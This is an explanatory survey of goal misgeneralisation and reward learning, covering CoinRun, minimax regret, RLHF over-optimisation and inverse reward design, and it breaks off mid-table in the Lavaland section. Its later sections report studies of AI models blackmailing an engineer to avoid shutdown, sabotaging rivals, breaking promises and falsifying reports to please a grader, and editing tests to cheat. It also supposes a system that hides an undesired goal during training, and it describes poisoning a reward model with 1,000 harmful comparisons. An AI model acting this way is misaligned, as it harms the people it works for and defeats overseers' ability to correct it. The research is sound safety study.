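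The goals "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the guide goes" both fit everything that happened in training, which included no episodes with a bad guide. In even one such episode, the two goals would have required different behaviour.

### Wrong goal, wrong reward or lack of skill

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is still capable but pursues the wrong goal. This failure is easy to confuse with two others.

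This failure differs from the one caused by a wrong reward function. The feeding robot was succeeding by the standard used to train it, whereas the sphere agent was failing by its own training standard and would have scored better by doing nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between an agent that exploits a bad reward function, which scores highly on it, and an agent with a misgeneralised goal, which scores poorly on a good reward function.

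The other is a lack of skill. Shah and colleagues require that the agent still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little further training would make it good at the task. When they turned the agent's view of the world upside down for comparison, it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary loss of ability. With the anti-expert, it still crossed difficult ground and reached one sphere after another.

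The agent could move around, but Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it could not solve the task if it never had a guide. Its inability to discover the right order alone may explain some of its errors, but not those in episodes where the guide was right at first and then went wrong. By then the agent had seen the right cycle and earned points for it. It would have carried on correctly if the guide had disappeared, but it followed the guide to the wrong spheres.

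Langosco and colleagues also give a mathematical test. It compares two explanations of the path that an agent takes. In one, the agent is heading for some goal, and the probability of the path is

P(path) = Σ P(goal) × P(path given goal)

summed over all the goals it might have. In the other, the agent follows a fixed rule that isn't aimed at anything. They tried this on a small grid. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the first explanation made the path several million times more probable than the second. For a policy that got stuck when it started from a new square, the test gave only a 7% chance that it was pursuing a goal at all.

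This is essentially inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), with the machine as the demonstrator. The method needs a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. Langosco and colleagues say these are hard to provide outside small examples.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a guide, or even reinforcement learning. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) mentions a language model that kept asking its user questions when it already had all the information it needed.

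### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

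Every level ended in a wall, so the goal of an agent that ran to the end could have been either to reach the wall or just to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so its goal was to move right.

But the agent's network also had a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part that chose the actions had learned different wrong goals. An engineer who looked only at the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

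When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents were much more likely to go for it, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that putting the coin somewhere in the right-hand fifth of each training level was also enough to make the agent go for it wherever it was.

Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on the corner until they let the cheese appear in quite a large area.

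Sometimes the training episodes are too short. In another game from Shah and colleagues, the agent gets points for apples and needs shields only while there are monsters around. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields long after the last monster had gone, while agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, switched almost entirely to apples.

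These 2022 experiments showed that a correct reward function isn't enough to give an agent the right goal. They used fairly small networks in simple games, and the experimenters set up most of them to produce the failure, so they don't show how common it is. They also don't show which of the possible wrong goals an agent will learn.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young studied that question with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Most then had a second stage of training with another object, such as a black diamond. The training mazes contained only one object, but the test mazes contained two, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some of which included a colour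 or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 mazes for each pair.

Training did not reward agents for having consistent preferences between objects, so an agent might have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check, Brown and Young used the Bradley-Terry model to give each object a score for each agent. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

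When these agents generalise in ways their designers did not intend, they usually do so in an orderly way. Someone who has tested an agent on some pairs can predict most of its other choices.

Agents relied more on shape than on colour, and the scores also depended on the agent's training history. Agents still valued features of their first goal after a second stage of training without those features. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, agents came to value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

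Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training history, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects. It gives every feature a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object is worth some fixed target amount. Suppose the target is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and every value starts at zero. Each of the object's two features then gains half of whatever is missing:

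| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the middle row, the agent already values red at 2 when the second stage begins, so the red diamond is only 2 short of the target. Red and diamond gain 1 each, and nothing reduces the value of cross. When this agent is then offered a blue cross and a blue diamond and reaches one of them, it chooses the diamond only 27% of the time, although its latest training was on red diamonds. An agent trained only on red diamonds would choose the blue diamond 88% of the time.

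The full method doesn't assume that features are equally easy to learn. If φ lists an object's features and w holds the underlying values, the object is worth φ·Sw, and training changes w to

w + Sᵀφ · (target − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

The matrix S makes some features count more than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Brown and Young estimated S from their data. They fitted 57 numbers in all and used them to predict the preferences of 298 agents (the original 108, plus 190 that had trained mostly with distracting objects in the maze).

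The method worked better than the alternatives it was tested against. It could predict the preferences of agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one. A version that used only the latest goal did clearly worse, but one that was given both goals without their order did almost as well as the full method. This suggests that which goals an agent has trained on usually matters more than their order.

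This is the first case here in which someone could forecast a wrong goal from the training plan, before testing the agent. But the mazes were designed to make that possible, since every object had one colour and one shape and the experimenters knew the full list. Someone would have to think of a goal like "go where the guide goes" before they could add it to such a list. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one random starting point for each training plan.

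Their result about early goals suggests that further training may not fully repair an agent. An agent that has learned to trust its guide might still trust guides to some extent after a second stage of training that rewards something else.

### Putting the exceptions into training

The CoinRun results suggest fixing this by including training situations where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed doing this for the sphere agent by training it with a variety of guides, including unreliable ones and ones with different goals, so that it would learn when to follow.

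In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three maze games to test how many exceptions an agent, here a mouse, needs in training to stop relying on a pattern that usually holds. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and there were usually far more chests than keys. With ordinary training, the agent needed exceptions in about 1% of levels in the dish game and about 10% in the other two.

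Rare exceptions may not help because ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one out of every thousand levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.001 on average. Training never finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may stop at the policy of always going to the corner.

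Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimise its worst regret instead:

choose the policy that minimises: the maximum over all levels of (best possible score in the level − the policy's score in the level)

The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any level where the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. By this measure, no policy can do worse, however rare those levels are.

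In practice, this requires an opponent, a second program that looks for levels where the mouse's regret is high and trains the mouse on them. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent can keep choosing levels where ignoring it leads to high regret. An opponent that looked for low scores would be less useful, because it could choose levels where the mouse can't reach the cheese at all. Regret in those levels is zero because no policy could do better.

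Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible loses at most ε on average in any mixture of levels the opponent could have chosen. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when exceptions are rare enough.

The experiments partly matched the theory. In the game with the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were exceptions, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version could edit levels as well as select them, and it calculated the best possible score exactly. It did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception.

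A program can calculate the best possible score exactly in a small maze, but in most real tasks it has to estimate that score, for example by using the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance in the exceptional levels, so the estimate there was too low and the regret appeared small. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training.

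The opponent also has to be able to reach the right situations. The method didn't help when no training level was an exception and the editor couldn't create one. For the sphere agent, the opponent would have to control the guide as well as the landscape. It would then have a strong incentive to produce an anti-expert, because few things would lower that agent's score more.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs a reward function that is correct in the rare levels. The designers of a maze game have one, but an agent that infers preferences from demonstrations does not. If the feeding robot had trained against an opponent like this with its learned reward function, it would have moved the spoon behind the patient's head even more reliably.

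Both varied training and minimax regret also depend on the unintended goal lowering the agent's reward during training. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has an undesired goal but knows that its designers will penalise it for pursuing that goal. It would therefore behave perfectly in every training level, however unusual, and have zero regret.

### Keeping several goals in mind

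Another approach is to have the agent identify the different goals that are consistent with its training. Stuart Armstrong has developed a method of this kind called concept extrapolation, which he and his colleagues tested on the coin game in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023).

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, as in the earlier experiments.
2. It then explores levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any information about reward.
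3. The program compares the new levels with the situations that did and didn't earn a reward in training. It ends up with two candidate reward functions, which agree about the old levels but not about the new ones.
4. The experimenters supply one bit of information, which says which candidate is right.

With that one bit, the agent pursued the coin, and it went back to collect it in a situation where an ordinary agent stayed stuck.

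Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version that never received the extra bit and maximised the average of the two candidates. Averaging didn't help the courier's agent, because it could take only one road on each trip. Averaging is more useful when an agent can satisfy both candidates, for example by going to the end of a level and then back for the coin. If the two goals conflict, as they do with an anti-expert, the agent still has to find out which is right.

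This method needs much less information about the true reward than minimax regret does, but it requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. It also requires some experience, even without rewards, of situations in which the candidates disagree. CoinRun is a favourable test because the coin and the end of the level are easy to tell apart once they are in different places. In a more complicated world, very many reward functions could fit the training data, and two candidates might both be wrong.

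The two obvious candidates for the sphere agent's goal would be following the guide and visiting the spheres in the right order. If the agent had been keeping track of both, its first penalty for following the guide would have been enough to rule out guide-following as the goal. Nobody would have had to supply more information, because the agent was already receiving the penalties.

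## Language models trained on human comparisons

The sphere agent pursued the wrong goal although its reward function was correct. Developers of language models face the same risk. They also face the feeding robot's risk, because the reward function they use is itself learned by a network.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. People compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so its answers score higher.

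Generalisation can fail in the reward model, which may give the wrong scores to answers unlike those that people compared. It can also fail in the language model, which may get high scores by pursuing something other than what its developers intended. The second failure is harder to notice because the scores and the answers can both look fine throughout training.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of the reward model's failure. Human judgements were too expensive to measure the true reward at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a language model against a smaller model's score. They could then plot that score, the proxy reward, against the large model's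 score, which they treated as the true reward.

The proxy reward kept rising. The true reward rose with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, and wrote d for its square root. The true reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

choosing the best of n answers: d·(a − b·d)

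reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and b reflects how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness. When the language model picks the best of n answers, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and further optimisation makes the answers worse.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

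where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy by this standard has a simple form: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/λ). This is the Boltzmann-rational rule again, weighted by what the language model was already likely to write.

A small example reproduces the curve. Suppose that just under 90% of a language model's answers are ordinary and worth 0, 10% are good and worth 2, and one in 10,000 is persuasive but false. These false answers are worth −10 each, but the reward model scores them at +10.

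| Penalty λ | Share of false answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 | 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 5.8% | 1.14 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 57% | 6.12 | −5.35 |

This reward model would misjudge only about one in 5,000 random pairs of the original answers. The penalty limits the damage because it keeps the language model close to answers like those that people compared. But outside an experiment, somebody has to choose λ without seeing the last column. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty also gave no better true reward than stopping training earlier, at any given distance from the starting model.

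Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the true reward also rises and then falls under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Shang and colleagues' point that errors about rare answers do little harm applies only to the upper rows of the table, because stronger optimisation makes those answers common.

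### Answers for different people

Over-optimisation creates unusual answers. A reward model can also fail on perfectly ordinary ones, if the person asking wants something that most people don't.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set respond to the same basic request but differ in how formal, concise, technical, objective and well organised they are. For each answer, a language model wrote a new request for which that answer was the most suitable of the four. In one set about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is matched to a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one to a request for a talk to teenagers. Each request also came in two paraphrases.

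A reward model that judged only general quality would rank the four answers in the same order for every request, so it would pick the right one exactly a quarter of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, a large language model prompted to rank all four answers, picked the right one 49.27% of the time. However, it gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request in only 16.34% of cases. The best purpose-built reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the right answer 49.16% of the time and gave the same ranking for all three wordings in 57.95% of cases.

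These scores look low compared with those that reward models get on tests with a single standard of quality. On one such test, RewardBench 2, where models also pick the best of four answers, a sister model built on Llama scores 83.8% and the Qwen version 77.9%. On RMGAP, the Llama version scores 46.62%, lower than the Qwen version. Choosing a reward model by its score on a general benchmark may therefore mean choosing the one that adapts less well to individual requests.

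RMGAP covers only one kind of shift, from the preferences of a typical user to those of a particular one. It doesn't test unfamiliar subjects or answers that a language model has optimised for a high score. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, and Zhou and Li checked only a fifth of the sets by hand, so some of the choices marked wrong may be defensible. They also don't establish whether a better score on RMGAP would lead to a better language model after training.

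### A thousand harmful comparisons

RMGAP shows reward models failing to adapt. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) shows the opposite problem, in which a small lesson generalises much too broadly.

They took the same two Skywork models, already trained on 26 million comparisons, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or personal finance. In each pair, the harmful answer was labelled as the preferred one. For example, when a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, the preferred answer says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, while the rejected one says a doctor should see the child today.

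Puri and Prakash then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields. A different language model had written these pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising one writer's style. Before the extra training, the Llama version never preferred the harmful answer. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven fields, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for safety at home. After the financial training, the equivalent figure was 97%.

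The control was another copy trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. It preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, which is too many to ignore but far short of a reversal.

An ordinary benchmark would hardly have revealed the problem. The Llama version lost about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2 after either kind of harmful training, and it still scored higher than the Qwen version without such training. Its score on the safety questions fell by 6.6 points to 89.8% after one kind and by 11 points to 85.3% after the other. This suggests that the models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than every kind of harm. The preference for harm was also weaker on broad questions, such as what to do when bored, where the models preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after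 financial training.

The internal changes help explain why so little data was enough. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, or vector, and the score depends on the angle between this vector and a fixed direction. In the original Llama version, the vectors for sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart. Narrow training, whether harmful or polite, reduced that angle to about 4 degrees. A small rotation was then enough to give the harmful answers higher scores, but only harmful training produced that rotation. Most of the reduction in angle had happened after 10 of the 63 training steps, when the model still scored the sound answer higher in more than nine pairs out of ten.

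Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model on the reversed scores, so they haven't shown that the damage would pass to one. Their direct comparison suggests that language models are less affected by this kind of training. Before it, the language model underlying the Llama version assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in about 25% of pairs, and training on the same 1,000 pairs raised this to at most 71%.

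### Serving the grader

Even a reward model with no errors would not settle what the language model learns from it. A model that learns to produce whatever the grader rewards will give the same answers as one that learns to give people what they want, as long as the grader rewards what people want. Similarly, following the guide looked the same as visiting the spheres in order while the guide was an expert.

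In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these two goals. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Such runs mostly use automatic graders, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests, but the same question applies to a reward model trained on human comparisons.

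Højmark and colleagues trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers, that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preferences in the model's instructions would be a poor test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and respond accordingly.

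Their early attempts described only one party's preference, and this didn't work. One model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So in the final method the documents always describe two parties who want opposite things:

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
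2. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the difference in how often they use double quotation marks shows whose preference has more influence.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

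They then applied it to four stages of the o3 run, using three harmless matters of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. Between the early and late stages, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set any two of the other parties against each other, the balance changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it had read.

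Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Stage of training | Promise broken: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

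Swapping the preferences roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early model and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late model. The late model had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so its behaviour changed because it read that the grader rewards honesty, even though in the same documents the leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

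These results come from one training run with short tasks, and they don't show how the released o3 behaves, because these copies had no safety training. But models from another source showed a similar pattern. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained an open OpenAI model in a way that taught it to cheat by editing the tests that checked its code. On one matter of style, the grader's average influence was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

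Training on situations where the two goals conflict worked in the coin example because the true reward was for reaching the coin. A language model trained on human comparisons gets its reward from the grader, so whenever the grader and the developers disagree on a training task, training favours what the grader prefers.

### Training that carried over

Anthropic found a different failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the model worked as an independent agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Almost all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools or actions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of correcting this. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in the three kinds of test.

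| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests; model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for behaving well | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The surprising result is in the second row, where thousands of examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation had very little effect. Adding the reasons accounted for most of the improvement. The advice in the last row was less similar to the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, but it did as well with a twenty-eighth of the text.

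The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

The methods differed in how well they worked outside the tests. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misconduct on a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice got the best overall score there. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Good test results after this kind of training are misleading, because the training removes the symptom that would have alerted developers to a problem.

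Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related study that Anthropic published in 2026, likewise found that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn what their specification contains.

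These results cover a few kinds of misconduct in one company's models. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found signs that what the models learned is still tied to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

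Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a bleaker overall assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that carried over best, and their first, most obvious attempt is an example of the poor generalisation Lindsey describes. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes it harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it behaved well for the intended reason.

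### Models built to generalise badly

Training that improves a language model on one set of questions can destroy its performance on another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built small models in which this happened (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, July 2026).

Researchers first trained a model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "A" and refuses those labelled "B", while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time and got about 40% of the questions right under either label. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled "A" then raised its accuracy on those to 63% and lowered its accuracy on those labelled "B" to zero. The reward depended only on correct answers, but the easiest way for the model to earn more of it was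 to imitate Alice every time.

The mathematics is simple if each character's behaviour stays fixed and training changes only the mixture:

probability of an answer = Σ wᵢ × (probability that character i gives it)

The weights wᵢ add up to one. Reinforcement learning changes the number that controls each weight at a rate of

wᵢ × (average reward of character i − average reward of the mixture)

so characters that earn less than the best eventually disappear. What each of them would have done outside training has no effect on which one survives.

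Another model had three characters, each with a cutoff year of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Each character answered questions labelled with years up to its cutoff and refused later ones. At first the 2024 character dominated. Training on questions from 2025 brought the 2025 character to 81%, and then training on questions from 2026 brought the 2026 character to 96%. After each round the model did well on the year it had just trained on, but it never answered a question from 2027. A developer who kept retraining on recent tasks would see steady success and still have a model that failed on the next year's tasks.

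Barzdukas and colleagues made this outcome inevitable, because none of their characters answered questions from 2027 and so training had no better character to select. They present the models as evidence that such failures are possible and as test cases for detection methods. It is unknown whether real language models contain characters as clearly defined as Alice and Bob, but the effect of changing Claude's name suggests that they contain something similar, if less defined.

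### Do pretrained models already know what people want?

There is a serious argument that preferences learned from human comparisons should generalise well in a pretrained language model. To predict what people write, the model has to learn what they want, regret, forgive and count as an excuse. Its training text describes thousands of people who broke a diet and were sorry. Human writing is full of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone, so a pretrained model starts with much of what an observer needs to tell preferences from mistakes.

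On this view, human feedback only has to pick out values that the model already represents, which could take much less data than teaching them from nothing. If a model had a thousand candidate ideas of what its trainers meant, ten well-chosen yes-or-no comparisons could in principle single out the right one. And because the model's idea of what people want comes from a wide range of human writing, it should apply in situations that the feedback never covered.

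Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended this position in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that moral judgements are common in the training data and fairly simple, so models learn them early, before they are capable enough to deceive anyone. Matthew Barnett argued the same year that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and that this removed much of an older worry that nobody would manage to specify human values.

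Early experience with RLHF supports them. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using tens of thousands of examples, almost all in English, and the model also became better at following instructions in other languages. The three million tokens of advice that changed how Claude acts as an agent are a more recent example. Even the reversed reward models fit the theory in part, because medical examples could hardly have changed how a model scored financial advice unless it already represented bad advice similarly in both fields.

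Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger replied to Barnett that they had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values. They expected it to be difficult to make the AI act on them. A pretrained model also understands con artists, flatterers and the murderous computers of science fiction, and feedback could make it act like any of them. Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 comparisons to train a reward model to prefer bad advice. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's blackmail came largely from pretraining, because a model without relevant safety training falls back on how AIs behave in stories.

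The most troublesome alternative to learning human values is learning to predict the grader. Representing what the grader rewards is useful to a capable model in training, and it fits the feedback better than human values do wherever the feedback is wrong. Suppose that raters prefer a persuasive but false answer on five tasks in a hundred. A model that gives people what they really want loses reward on those five tasks, while a model that gives the answers it predicts raters will prefer does not. More feedback with the same flaw further favours predicting the raters.

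An optimist can answer that a model that starts close to human values may never move far enough to discover this strategy, particularly if training is short and moving is strongly penalised. The o3 results give some support to both sides, since the early copy was only slightly more responsive to the grader than to OpenAI's leadership, but the difference was large after much more reinforcement learning.

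In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) accepts much of the optimists' case but rejects their conclusion. Hubinger thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and has almost no preference between trusting the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on ideal reflection and those an average person would. Hubinger worries about later systems, which will train for longer on real-world tasks and do work that people can't easily check. Light training on human comparisons has left most models close to what people wanted, but there is much weaker evidence that this will continue under heavy training against imperfect graders.

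## A robot that treats its stated reward as evidence

Many of the agents described so far failed because they maximised a single reward function as if it were certain, even where little evidence supported it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat even a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants.

In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly across dirt and grass, keeping off the grass where possible. She tests the reward function on maps of dirt and grass, and it works well. The robot then goes somewhere with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the reward function contains no penalty for it. If the robot follows the reward function literally, it may take the shortest route, which goes through the lava.

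### What a stated reward is evidence of

Inverse reward design needs a behavioural model of the designer, which describes how their true reward function leads them to write down a particular one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to state a reward function to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule again, applied to the choice of a reward function:

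P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Suppose that every reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. If the designer has stated the weights w̃, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

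P(w) is the probability of w before the designer stated anything. φ̃ lists the average features of the routes that the robot takes in training when it follows w̃, so w·φ̃ is the average reward of those routes if w is true. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function that the designer could have stated. Without Z(w), the formula would favour any w that gives all routes a high reward, whatever the designer had stated.

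A small example shows what the robot learns. On the training map, a shortcut across one grass cell saves 3 points' worth of time. The designer can state that grass costs 0 or 5 and that lava costs 0 or 10, and the truth is also one of these four combinations. The designer states that grass costs 5 and lava costs 0, so the robot goes round the grass. With β at 1, the chance of that statement depends on the truth as follows:

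| True reward | Chance of stating "grass 5, lava 0" |
|---|---|
| Grass 5, lava 0 | 0.44 |
| Grass 5, lava 10 | 0.44 |
| Grass 0, lava 0 | 0.02 |
| Grass 0, lava 10 | 0.02 |

The stated reward multiplies the odds that grass carries a penalty by about 19. It doesn't change the odds for lava, because the training map has no lava, so both lava weights lead to the same route there. The robot therefore stays uncertain about what the designer's tests didn't cover.

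The robot also ignores the 0 that the designer wrote for lava. That is right if the designer forgot about lava or filled in the number carelessly. But if the designer knows the robot is fireproof and writes 0 on purpose, the robot is still as unsure about lava as before.

### Uncertainty is not caution

Now the robot meets lava and can either go round it or take a shortcut across one lava cell. Going round is worth 0. Crossing is worth +3 if lava carries no penalty and −7 if the penalty is 10. The table compares three ways of deciding whether to cross.

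| Probability that lava costs 10 | Follow the stated reward | Maximise expected reward | Maximise the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3, crosses | −2, goes round | −7, goes round |
| 0.2 | +3, crosses | +1, crosses | −7, goes round |

Uncertainty alone keeps the robot out of the lava at even odds, but not at a probability of 0.2. A robot that maximises expected reward uses only the average penalty for lava, so at 0.2 it behaves exactly like a robot that is certain the penalty is 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a planner discards the uncertainty that the inference produced. Avoiding the lava at 0.2 requires a separate decision to be cautious.

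If 0.2 is the right probability, crossing is better on average. The case for caution is that the probability may be badly wrong. Alice's reward function provides no information about lava, so the 0.2 comes entirely from whatever the robot assumed at the start.

Rewards have no natural zero, so a robot that plans for the worst case can choose differently depending on where the zero is set. Suppose it measures rewards relative to crossing the lava rather than relative to going round. Crossing is then worth 0, while going round is worth −3 if lava is harmless and +7 if it isn't. The worst case for going round is −3, so the robot drives into the lava. It will choose whichever of two options serves as the zero unless the other is better under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the best was the average of the features on the robot's training routes.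 With that reference point, the robot falls back on routes like those that Alice tested.

### Four versions of Lavaland

They tested the method on small simulated maps, which they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells on the test maps were lava. The robot drew a sample of reward functions from its posterior and, at each step of a route, counted the lowest reward that any of them gave. There were four conditions:

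| Condition | What the robot could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Each terrain type separately, including lava | Avoided the lava |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that agreed in training; lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other | Preferred a target that both sensors recognised |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | Nearly as good as the first two |
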